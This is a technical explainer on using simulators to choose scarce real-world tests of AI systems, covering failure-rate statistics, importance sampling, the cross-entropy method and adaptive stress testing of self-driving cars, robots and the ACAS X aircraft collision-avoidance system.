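# Using simulation to allocate scarce real-world tests of AI systems

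## Why real tests are scarce and what a simulator can contribute

People who build or regulate AI systems test them to learn how often and in what ways they fail. Many of these tests cost almost nothing. Others are slow, expensive or dangerous, such as driving a car on public roads, working a robot arm until its joints wear, or letting a software agent act on live websites and accounts. An evaluator can often run these tests in a *simulator* instead, which is a program that imitates the surroundings in which the system will act. For example, an evaluator who can do 10,000 simulated runs and 100 real ones has to decide which 100 real tests to run and what to conclude from the two sets of results together.

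The *system under test* is the AI system being evaluated, such as a driving stack (the full set of software that drives a car), a robot's controller, a language model or an agent. A *scenario* is one complete test situation, meaning the starting conditions plus everything the environment does during the test. For a car, that includes the weather, the road and every move of every other driver. A *real test* is a trial in the real world, or on live systems, whose cost or risk limits how many anyone can run. The *deployment distribution* is how often each scenario occurs in actual use. A failure rate means little without it, because the same car fails at different rates on dry suburban streets and on a freeway at night.

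In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Chen, Mahboob and Weng give the usual reasons why real tests are few in robotics: trials take time and money, safety limits what engineers may try, hardware wears out, and conditions vary from one trial to the next. A further, statistical reason would remain even if each trial were fairly cheap.

### What random testing can show

The simplest way to use the 100 real tests is Monte Carlo testing, which doesn't involve the simulator. The evaluator draws 100 scenarios at random from the deployment distribution, runs the system in each, and divides the number of failures by 100. This estimate of the failure rate is correct on average, regardless of how the system works.

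Its weakness is noise. With n tests and a true failure rate of p, the estimate has a standard error (roughly, the typical size of its error) of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system that fails one time in ten, 100 tests give a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the estimate will fall between about 4% and 16% about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tests.

That may be good enough for a system that fails one time in ten. For a system that fails once in 1,000 scenarios it is nearly useless, since 100 random tests will show no failures about 90% of the time. When failures are rare, the error should be judged relative to the failure rate. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, put the number of runs needed for a relative error of ε at roughly 1/(p × ε²), where p is the failure rate. Estimating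 a one-in-1,000 rate to within 20% of its value therefore takes about 25,000 runs, more than the evaluator's whole simulated budget.

If a system passes n independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A system with failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 real tests without a failure, the bound is 3%, which might be acceptable for a robot that stacks boxes but would be far too high for a car that meets thousands of scenarios a week.

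Road-vehicle engineers use the same rule. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of an emergency brake that sometimes activates for no reason. The required test distance is −ln(α) divided by the highest acceptable rate of these false activations, where α is the tolerated chance of passing a system that should fail. At α = 5%, the distance is again three divided by the rate.

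Even good systems often fail this test. If the brake misfires once, the system has failed, and a new test has to start from zero. The engineers may not keep driving to make up for the misfire, because extending a test until it comes out well raises the chance of a false pass. By the formula, a brake that misfires at half the permitted rate would pass only about 22% of the time. Engineers can plan in advance to tolerate one misfire, which raises that figure to about 31% but increases the required distance by more than half.

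### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the policy research organisation RAND, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Crashes killed 32,719 people on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

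That figure is a lower bound, since it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the fleet would have to drive to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and how far to have an 80% chance of showing that it is 20% safer than human drivers, if it is.

| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
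|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. If the true improvement were 5%, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles. But the same fleet could drive the 3.9 million miles needed for injuries in two months, so how scarce real tests are depends heavily on which failure the evaluator cares about.

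The human benchmark has changed little since. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American fatality rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which would make the failure-free distance 210 to 270 million miles. But driverless mileage has grown, and by the end of June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

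Those miles are enough to measure the more common failures. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. An independent study of about 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. The company also pools miles from successive software and hardware releases, whereas the 2016 calculation assumes a constant failure rate.

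The rates also apply only to the mix of roads they were measured on, which in Waymo's comparison is surface streets in cities with no appreciable snow. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones prompted California regulators to step in. A good record over hundreds of millions of miles on city streets is weak evidence about safety in freeway construction zones. To estimate a rate for freeways, an evaluator has to draw scenarios from freeways.

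### Three jobs for a simulator

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods alongside road driving, including simulation, and that some uncertainty would remain even then. Developers can use simulation in at least three ways: to estimate a failure rate, to find failures, or to choose which real tests to run. Each use requires different things from the simulator and goes wrong in different ways.

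To estimate a failure rate, the evaluator runs the system many times in the simulator and reports how often it fails there. O'Kelly and colleagues did this for a complete driving system on a simulated highway, where the other cars were controlled by models of human drivers trained on public traffic recordings. They counted a run as dangerous if the time left before a collision ever fell below a set threshold. They sampled dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, which produced dangerous runs 2 to 20 times as fast as random sampling would, and used importance weights to correct the estimated rate.

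Finding failures is a more modest aim. The evaluator searches the simulator for scenarios in which the system fails and gives them to the engineers. This doesn't estimate a failure rate, and a search that finds nothing proves little, since the evaluator may have looked in the wrong places. But each failure found is a specific claim that someone can check, often with a single real test. O'Kelly and colleagues could also rank their dangerous scenarios by how likely each would be in ordinary traffic, which helps engineers decide what to fix first.

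To choose real tests with a simulator, the evaluator uses the 10,000 simulated runs to work out where the 100 real runs would be most informative. The evaluator then carries out those 100 runs and computes the failure rate from their results only.

### Whose failure rate is it?

A rate computed entirely in a simulator describes the simulated world. For example, a robot arm that unloads a dishwasher might drop one mug in 100 in a simulator where every mug is dry, but ten in 100 in a real kitchen, where the mugs come out wet. The difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the matching real situation is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

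Running more simulations doesn't close this gap. With 10,000 runs, the evaluator knows the simulated drop rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, and with a million, to within 0.01, but both estimates are for dry mugs. Making the kitchen look more realistic wouldn't help either. Closing the gap depends on the simulator's *fidelity*, which is how closely it reproduces the part of the world that affects the result. In this case, that part is the grip between rubber and wet glaze.

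O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their accident probability is meaningful only to the extent that they can estimate how traffic really behaves, and their recordings show human drivers reacting to one another, with no driverless car among them. Waymo also cites a simulated rate. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who was responding. These results are evidence about the kinds of crashes people have, but not about crashes that only a driverless car would cause, because the sample contains none.

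Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce how far a car must drive on real roads, including virtual driving. They gave virtual driving their lowest mark for readiness and found no method that could completely replace road tests.

An evaluator can also use the same imperfect simulator to choose the real tests. Suppose the evaluator draws 10,000 scenarios from the deployment distribution, and the system fails in 500 of them in simulation. The evaluator uses these results only to sort the scenarios into a flagged group (the 500 failures, or 5% of use) and an unflagged group (the other 95%), then runs 50 randomly chosen scenarios from each group for real. If the system fails in 10 of the 50 flagged scenarios and none of the 50 unflagged ones, the estimated real failure rate is 5% × 20% + 95% × 0% = 1%, compared with 5% in simulation.

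The simulator was useful even though its estimate of the failure rate was off by a factor of five. The final estimate counts only failures that happened in the real world, and it weights each group of scenarios by its true share of use. If the unflagged scenarios are safe, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. Random testing would need around 1,200 real tests to match that.

Chen and colleagues describe the same divide in the robotics literature. In one family of methods, evaluators use the simulator mainly to choose which data to collect from real trials. In the other, they start from simulated scores and have to correct them, for instance by running some scenarios both in simulation and in the real world.

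This method has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the shares of 5% and 95%, so if the deployment distribution is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, however good the real tests are. Second, it leaves much uncertainty about the unflagged group, which makes up nearly all of actual use. By the rule of three, 50 tests there without a failure leave an upper bound of 6% on the group's failure rate. Suppose the simulator has missed something, and the system really fails in one unflagged scenario in 200. The true overall rate is then about 1.5%. The estimate is still right on average, but it has lost most of its extra precision, and about 78% of the time the 50 tests will show no failures. They do give the evaluator some chance of seeing the problem. If all 100 real tests had gone to the flagged group, they could not have revealed these failures, and a thousand more tests in that group would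 not have helped.

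## Importance sampling: drawing more of the dangerous scenarios

*Importance sampling* means testing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and giving each failure found there less weight. A simple form of this was to give half of the real tests to the flagged 5% of scenarios and then weight each group by its true share.

Physicists developed importance sampling around 1950 to calculate how much radiation gets through a thick shield. In a plain simulation nearly every particle stops inside the shield, so the physicists steered particles towards the far side and scaled down each one's contribution to compensate. The method later spread to equipment reliability, finance, insurance and telecommunications. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) brought it to automated cars, and researchers have since extended it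 to robots and to the text that language models receive.

### Why the reweighted average is correct

Let d(x) be the probability of scenario x under the deployment distribution. The evaluator draws scenarios from a *proposal distribution*, q(x), which makes dangerous scenarios more likely. Each scenario has an *importance weight*, w(x) = d(x)/q(x). If a scenario is ten times as common under the proposal as in deployment, its weight is 0.1.

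The evaluator draws n scenarios from the proposal and runs the system in each. Let cᵢ be 1 if test i ends in failure and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) cᵢ

To see why this is right on average, let f(x) be the chance that the system fails in scenario x. A single test draws x with probability q(x), and then contributes w(x) with probability f(x). Summed over all scenarios, its expected contribution is

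Σ q(x) × [d(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ d(x) f(x) = p

The proposal cancels, so the weighted estimate equals, on average, the failure rate in actual use. Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased*. In the flagged example, each flagged failure had a weight of 5%/50% = 0.1, so ten of them in 100 tests gave an estimate of 10 × 0.1/100 = 1%.

The cancellation works only if the proposal gives some probability to every scenario that occurs in use and can end in failure. If q(x) is zero for such a scenario, that scenario drops out of the sum, and the estimate is too low by its contribution, however many tests the evaluator runs. As long as the condition holds, the estimate is right on average, even if q is a very poor choice.

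### The ideal proposal

A poor proposal makes the estimate noisier. The estimate's variance is [Σ d(x)² f(x)/q(x) − p²]/n, which is large when the system can fail in scenarios that the proposal rarely draws.

If each scenario always turns out the same way, the best proposal draws only failures, in proportion to how often each one occurs in use. Every test then fails and every weight equals the failure rate p, so a single test gives the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, but it is a useful target.

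Outcomes usually vary between attempts at the same scenario, so a robot may drop a mug on one attempt and hold it on the next. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) derives the best proposal for this case, with q(x) proportional to d(x) × √f(x). Because of the square root, a scenario that is 100 times as likely to fail as an equally common one gets only ten times as many tests. Safer scenarios still get a reasonable share of the tests because any failure there would have a large weight in the estimate.

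### A worked example

Suppose a simulator sorts all scenarios into two groups. In the dangerous group, which makes up 1% of use, the system fails 8% of the time. In the safe group, which makes up the other 99%, it fails once in a million uses. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.08 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.08%, and nearly all of it comes from the dangerous group.

For a standard error equal to 10% of that rate, the evaluator needs about 125,000 trials with random testing. The best split allocates tests in proportion to each group's share of scenarios times the square root of its failure rate. This is 0.01 × √0.08 = 0.00283 for the dangerous group and 0.99 × √0.000001 = 0.00099 for the safe group, so the dangerous group gets 74% of the tests. A failure there has a weight of about 0.0135, and a failure in the safe group has a weight of about 3.8. By the variance formula, this split needs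 only about 2,200 trials.

Now suppose the simulator has missed a fault, and the system really fails once in 1,000 trials in the "safe" group. The true overall rate is 0.179%, more than twice the rate estimated from the simulator. With the same split, the evaluator would need about 118,000 trials to measure the true rate to within 10%, compared with about 56,000 for random testing without the simulator.

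As in the flagged example, a wrong simulator makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average as long as the tests are real and the shares of 1% and 99% are correct.

### Why a small sample can hide the problem

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for an evaluator who runs the tests only once. Suppose the evaluator trusts the simulator and stops after 2,200 trials. About 570 of them fall in the safe group, and there is a 57% chance that all 570 pass. If they do, the estimate is about 0.08%, with a calculated standard error of about 0.007 percentage points, although the true rate is 0.18%. The standard error is misleadingly small because it is calculated from the same sample, which contains no failures from the safe group.

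If one safe scenario fails, it adds 3.8/2,200, or 0.17 percentage points, and the estimate rises to about 0.25%. So the evaluator will probably get an estimate that is much too low or much too high. One heavily weighted failure among about 130 lightly weighted ones is the best available evidence that the simulator is wrong, even though it may look like a fluke.

A common defence against large weights is to draw a fixed share of the tests directly from the deployment distribution. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2, and the evaluation needs at most about twice as many trials as random testing. In the worked example, it needs far fewer than that.

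| How the evaluator draws the tests | Trials needed if the simulator is right | Trials needed if it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| At random from actual use | 125,000 | 56,000 |
| 74% from the dangerous group | 2,200 | 118,000 |
| Half at random, half by the 74% split | 3,500 | 50,000 |

If the simulator is right, the mixture needs 3,500 trials, 1,300 more than the pure split. If the simulator is wrong, there is about an 11% chance that those 3,500 trials show no failure in the safe group, compared with 57% for the pure split's 2,200 trials.

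### Searching for a good proposal

With two groups, the evaluator can work out the best split by hand. But a driving scenario can have hundreds of adjustable quantities, and nobody knows in advance which combinations cause crashes. The *cross-entropy method*, which the statistician Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, finds a good proposal by repeated trial:

1. Choose a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as the average gap between two cars, and draw a batch of scenarios from one member of the family.
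2. Run the system in each scenario, keep the scenarios that end in failure, and give each its importance weight.
3. Refit the parameters to these weighted failures.
4. Draw the next batch from the refitted distribution, and repeat until the parameters settle.

The refitting step picks the member of the family closest to the ideal proposal in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The evaluator can do this without knowing the failure rate p, because p enters the calculation only as a constant factor and doesn't affect which parameters are best. For some families the refitting is simple. If a quantity follows an exponential distribution, for example, its new mean is the weighted average of that quantity among the failures in the last batch.

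The method has nothing to fit if a batch contains no failures. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) therefore recommends starting from a distribution that already makes dangerous scenarios more likely. O'Kelly and colleagues instead began with a looser definition of failure. They refitted the distribution to the most dangerous 1% of each batch, judged by how close the car came to a collision, which gradually moved it towards the events they wanted to measure. This requires a graded measure of danger, not just a record of pass or fail.

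### Lane changes and a full driving stack

Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when a human driver cuts in front of an automated car. They had recordings of 403,581 lane changes, collected by 98 instrumented cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and used the about 174,000 in which the gap was closing. From these they modelled the speed of the car cutting in, the gap, and the time left before a collision. They tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake based on that of a 2011 Volvo.

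They estimated three rates, each to within 20% at 80% confidence. Estimating the crash rate took 4,020 simulated miles, whereas ordinary driving would have required 47.1 million, almost 12,000 times as many. Ordinary driving would have required about 19,000 times as many miles for injuries, and about 2,800 times as many for conflicts, in which the automated car merely gets too close.

Importance sampling produced only part of these savings. To estimate the conflict rate, Zhao and colleagues needed 364 simulated lane changes with the cross-entropy proposal and about 5,900 without it, a 16-fold difference. The rest came from skipping the 7.6 miles of driving between one lane change and the next, which any simulation of isolated lane changes would do.

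Huang and colleagues later found that a single curve fitted to all the traffic recordings mostly reflects ordinary driving and can fit badly at the extremes, where the crashes are. The importance weights come from these curves, so errors at the extremes carry over into the estimated crash rate. The researchers instead fitted each curve in separate pieces, which made the estimates more accurate and more efficient.

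O'Kelly and colleagues attempted a much larger problem. Their scenario had six cars on about 2 km of a Californian highway and roughly 500 adjustable quantities, 404 of which controlled the other drivers' behavior. In scenarios drawn from their proposal, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster.

The gains were smaller than for lane changes. For a driving system without cameras, 100,000 reweighted runs gave an estimated rate of 20 per million for the rarest events, with a standard error of 9 per million, compared with 14 for the same number of plain runs. But finding the proposal had taken 100 batches of 5,000 runs. If O'Kelly and colleagues had used all 600,000 runs for plain sampling, the standard error would have been about 5 per million, so for this one estimate the search used more runs than it saved. The search was more worthwhile for a camera-based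 system, where only 20,000 search runs cut the standard error for the rarest events from 46 to 18 per million.

The results also contain a possible sign of missed failures. For the system without cameras, the reweighted estimate was below that of a 1.3-million-run baseline at three of the four danger thresholds. At one of those three, the estimates were 0.108% and 0.133%, about 2.5 standard errors apart. For the camera-based system, the reweighted estimate was below the plain one at all four thresholds. This could be chance, especially as the thresholds share the same runs, but a proposal that neglects some kinds of failure would also tend to produce low estimates.

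### Learning from weaker versions of the system

When failures are very rare and a test returns only pass or fail, the cross-entropy method gets almost no information to learn from. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had this problem with a simulated humanoid whose task was to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so collecting enough falls to learn a pattern would have taken longer than the training.

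To solve this, they used data from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell far more often. During training they recorded each starting position, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent fell. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from each starting position. To choose a test, they drew a starting position from the ordinary distribution and kept it with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted chance of failure. They ran the agent only from the positions they kept. Screening a position takes almost no effort compared with running a test, so they could reject large numbers of safe positions. They also tried the method on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall.

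| Median or estimated number of runs | Car, random testing | Car, with predictor | Humanoid, random testing | Humanoid, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor helped much more with finding a failure than with measuring the failure rate. To find a failure, the evaluator can keep trying the kind of scenario that looks most likely to produce one, but measuring the rate requires a sample of every kind that matters. Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against 5 million plain runs of the car and 20 million of the humanoid. This check is stronger evidence that the estimates are accurate than a small calculated error, which can also be small because the sample missed failures.

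The predictor only needs to estimate the relative risk of different scenarios, because overstating every risk by the same factor leaves the proposal unchanged. This works only if the final agent fails in ways related to those of its predecessors. The predictor would underrate a new kind of failure that appears late in training, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that with few samples the estimated failure rate would then often be too low.

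They also give some reasons for optimism. Weaker agents fail more, so a predictor trained on them usually overestimates the risk of failure. For the humanoid, they designed the predictor to rate unfamiliar starting positions as riskier. An evaluator can also run random tests alongside those chosen using the predictor, and use the random tests' result if they turn up several failures. This requires at most twice as many tests as random testing alone.

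Rerunning the exact situations that had caused failures in training was simpler but less reliable. One of the five humanoids passed every rerun and still failed in other situations. A predictor also suits an evaluator with few real tests because the records it is built from already exist. However, both experiments took place entirely in simulation, with simulated runs standing in for expensive real ones.

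### Adversarial traffic, and a real car on a test track

Long drives through traffic are harder for importance sampling than a single lane change. If the evaluator alters the behaviour of many cars over many seconds, each test's weight is the product of one ratio per altered decision. The product of hundreds of these ratios is usually close to zero and occasionally enormous, so a few tests dominate the estimate.

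Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, dealt with this by altering few of the manoeuvres in a simulated highway drive. At each second, they scored every possible manoeuvre of each nearby car by multiplying the probability that a human driver would make it by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. They calculated the chance of a crash with a stand-in model of the tested car, since evaluators usually don't know exactly how the real one behaves. Only the car with the highest total score could then have its manoeuvre drawn from an altered distribution, while the others drove as they do in the recordings. Fewer than 2% of the nearby cars' manoeuvres came from the altered distribution.

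They tested two simulated driving systems in 400-metre runs. For one system, random testing needed 43.9 million runs and their method needed 87,400, about 500 times fewer. For the other, which crashed less often, the number fell from 141 million to 23,200, about 6,000 times fewer. The reweighted crash rates agreed with those from ordinary simulated traffic, and for the safer system, so did the rates for each of five crash types.

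Feng and colleagues drew some of the altered car's manoeuvres from ordinary human behaviour, as in the half-and-half mixture above, to guard against errors in the stand-in model. They tried shares of 10%, 30% and 50%. The most efficient share was 50% for the first system and 30% for the safer one, and they recommend 50% as a compromise. Relying less on the stand-in model therefore often made testing faster, as well as protecting against the model's errors.

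Feng and colleagues built the simulated traffic from recordings made in daylight on dry roads, so these crash rates are no guide to rain or darkness.

*Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (University of Michigan, 2023) describes how the group tested real cars on an urban track in Ann Arbor and a highway track in nearby Ypsilanti while virtual cars manoeuvred around them. The researchers trained the virtual drivers only on the dangerous moments in traffic data, leaving out the long stretches of normal driving. The university reports that this made testing thousands of times faster and cut the required test miles by 99.99%.

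Using a physical car removes one source of error, since nobody has to model how it steers and brakes. The other drivers' behaviour is still simulated, so a wrong traffic model can bias the answer. The test also can't show how well the car's sensors detect other vehicles, because there are none on the track.

### Aiming for an upper bound

A proposal fitted to known failures tends to draw more failures of the same kind. Take a drone that crashes if a gust pushes it more than 3 units to the right or 2.7 units to the left, where gusts follow a standard normal distribution. The true crash rate is 0.48%, and leftward gusts cause 72% of the crashes. Suppose the search finds the rightward crashes first and centres the proposal on rightward gusts of 3 units. The estimate is still unbiased, because the proposal can draw a dangerous leftward gust, but it will do so only about six times in a billion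 draws. In practice, the evaluator will report a crash rate of 0.135% with a small error.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that, for this kind of case, the true relative error grows exponentially as failures become rarer, while the error calculated from the sample usually stays modest. The standard check for a reliable estimate therefore usually misses the large error when failures are very rare.

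Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, built a two-dimensional problem whose failures cluster around two separate points. A cross-entropy search with a single bell-shaped proposal found only one of the points and underestimated the failure rate by about 50%, though its estimated relative error was below 5% in most settings. A proposal with two peaks was accurate, but an evaluator testing an unfamiliar system wouldn't know in advance to use two peaks.

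One response is to report an upper bound instead of a best estimate. The rule of three gives a bound that is valid no matter what the simulator has missed, but that bound is loose. In the worked example, 570 safe-group tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.53% on that group's failure rate, more than six times the overall rate the evaluator would have reported.

Arief and colleagues get tighter bounds by assuming that if a scenario causes a failure, any scenario that is more extreme in every respect also causes one. Under this assumption, a system that passes a test would also pass any test that is milder in every respect. Each passed test therefore rules out failure in many other scenarios, and they treat any scenario not ruled out this way as a possible failure.

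The method starts with a batch of tests, which the evaluator uses to train a neural network to separate failures from passes. The evaluator then lowers the network's threshold for predicting a failure until the predicted failure region contains every scenario that the passed tests haven't cleared. This region is larger than the true failure region, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure rate.

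In the second stage, the evaluator estimates that probability by importance sampling. The proposal distribution has one peak at the most likely scenario in each part of the region. The evaluator can calculate all of these points because the region now comes from a known neural network rather than an unknown system. If the assumption holds, the estimate will, with high probability, be no more than a small chosen fraction below the true rate.

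Arief and colleagues tried this on a simulated car following a human driver who speeds up and slows down at random 15 times in a minute. Random testing produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The simple cross-entropy method gave a steady estimate, but better-spread proposals gave higher ones, which suggests that the steady estimate was too low. The new method produced upper and lower bounds on the crash rate. By their calculation, it could check whether that rate was below one in 100 million with 1,000 runs in under seven minutes, while random testing would take 3.7 months.

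The guarantee assumes that more extreme scenarios are always worse, which isn't true of every system. For example, a sharp cut-in might trigger a car's emergency brake while a gentler one doesn't, so the car could crash only in the gentler scenario. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no guarantee in such cases. Their search for the most likely failures also assumes that the random inputs follow a normal distribution, though they expect it could be extended to other distributions.

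An upper bound is also of limited use for comparing two versions of a system with similar failure rates, because the safer version may have the looser bound. For this reason, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, went back to estimating the failure rate directly. They still used a neural network to place the proposal's peaks, but they didn't enlarge the failure region, and they counted only failures that occurred in the final tests. They needed 43 times fewer samples than random testing to reach a 10% relative error, and more than 600 times fewer for a traffic-sign classifier. But they gave up the guarantee that came with the upper bound, so the estimate can again be too low, without warning, if the network misses a group of failures.

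## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the likeliest failure

*Adaptive stress testing* uses a simulator to search for the most probable way a system can fail. It produces a step-by-step scenario that ends in a failure, whereas importance sampling produces a failure rate. Researchers developed the method in the mid-2010s while testing ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft.

### A system that almost never fails

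Large airliners carry equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision threatens. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe testing ACAS X prototypes for the FAA. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

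Random simulation produced few near-collisions to study. In about 6 million simulated encounters, they occurred about once in 5,700 encounters with a prototype of ACAS X and about once in 4,600 with TCAS.

The system was also a black box. The regulator supplied compiled software that kept a hidden record of earlier moments in the encounter, so the team couldn't read or set its internal state. Other researchers had tried to prove mathematically that ACAS X was safe, but such proofs must cover every possible case, which usually means simplifying the system or checking only parts of it. Importance sampling works on a black box, but Lee and colleagues objected that it ignores the order of events. An encounter lasts up to 50 one-second steps, and a search that has found a promising opening can run more simulations of what follows it.

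### Scoring a path to failure

A *disturbance* is everything random that the environment does in one step, such as a pilot starting a turn. Let p(xₜ | sₜ) be the probability of disturbance xₜ when the simulator is in state sₜ. (For continuous quantities it is a probability density.) The search looks for the path that maximises

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the path ending in failure

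Without the probabilities, the problem would be too easy, because a hostile enough environment can make almost any system fail. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment. Engineers learn more from failures that are more likely to happen.

Lee and colleagues turned this aim into a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually learns which actions score well. Here the program's actions are the disturbances. It scores as follows:

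- At each ordinary step, it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), so unlikely disturbances cost more.
- If the encounter ends in a near-collision, it receives a fixed bonus, which may be zero.
- If the encounter ends safely, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, which is how far apart the aircraft were at their closest.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failing path scores highest among the failing paths. Suppose one failure needs two disturbances, each with a probability of one in ten, and another needs a single disturbance with a probability of one in 1,000. With natural logarithms, the first scores −4.6 and the second −6.9. A safe path on which nothing unusual happens would score close to zero before the penalty, so the penalty has to be large. If it were only 3, the safe path would outscore both failures.

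The miss distance also guides the search before it has found any failure, because a miss of 600 feet scores better than one of 3,000.

### Searching through random seeds

The team couldn't set the software's internal state, but they could control the simulator's randomness. A simulator gets its random values from a generator that always produces the same values from the same starting number, or *seed*. The search picks a seed for each step, and the simulator returns the probability of the resulting disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. To return to an earlier moment, the search restarts the encounter and replays the seeds that led to it.

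Lee and colleagues chose the seeds with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a branching record of the choices tried so far. Each run has four stages:

1. Start at the beginning of the encounter and follow branches already in the tree. At each moment, take the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average score that has followed from that seed, N is the number of visits to this moment, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed here, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials.
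2. Add a new seed at a moment only if the number already tried there is below kN^α. With the team's settings (k = 0.5 and α = 0.85), a moment with 100 visits has about 25 seeds. Without this limit, the search would keep trying new seeds and never learn which were good.
3. On reaching a moment that isn't yet in the tree, add it, then finish the encounter with random seeds.
4. Add up the score, update the averages along the path, and save the path if it is the best so far.

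The search returns a list of at most 50 seeds that replays the whole encounter exactly. It would converge on the best path with unlimited runs, but it can miss that path in the few thousand runs the team used.

### Near-collisions in ACAS X

The team drew 100 starting situations for encounters between two aircraft from a statistical model of American radar data. They ran the search 2,000 times from each situation and found near-collisions in 18 of them. Random simulation with the same computing time on a laptop found none.

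The 18% isn't a failure rate, because the search chose the disturbances and the starting situations were already likely to lead to a near-collision. For the other 82 situations, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

In several failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond to the first instruction, so a pilot told to climb away from the other aircraft began climbing from below it. In others, a pilot at first manoeuvred against the instruction, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely.

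Lee and colleagues considered many of these cases extremely unlikely in practice, and some even less likely than their simulator implied. Real pilots get an early warning of nearby traffic, which makes sudden manoeuvres towards it rarer, but the simulator didn't model this effect. It also gave the aircraft noise-free sensors and pilots who always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay. The search therefore couldn't find failures caused by a noisy sensor or by a pilot who ignored an instruction.

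With three aircraft, the team found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting situations. In some of these near-collisions, all three aircraft received the same instruction and so gained no vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three can receive conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find real design weaknesses as well as oddities of the simulator.

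### Failures of the new system but not the old

A regulator replacing one system with another also wants to know where the new one is worse. To find such cases, Lee and colleagues ran two copies of the simulator in parallel with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS. The score rewarded a near-collision in the ACAS X copy and penalised one in the TCAS copy. It also rewarded a small miss distance with ACAS X, a large one with TCAS, and likely disturbances in both. The tree search needed no changes, since it still chose seeds and received a single score.

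| Failure sought | Starting situations | Runs from each | Situations where the search found one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

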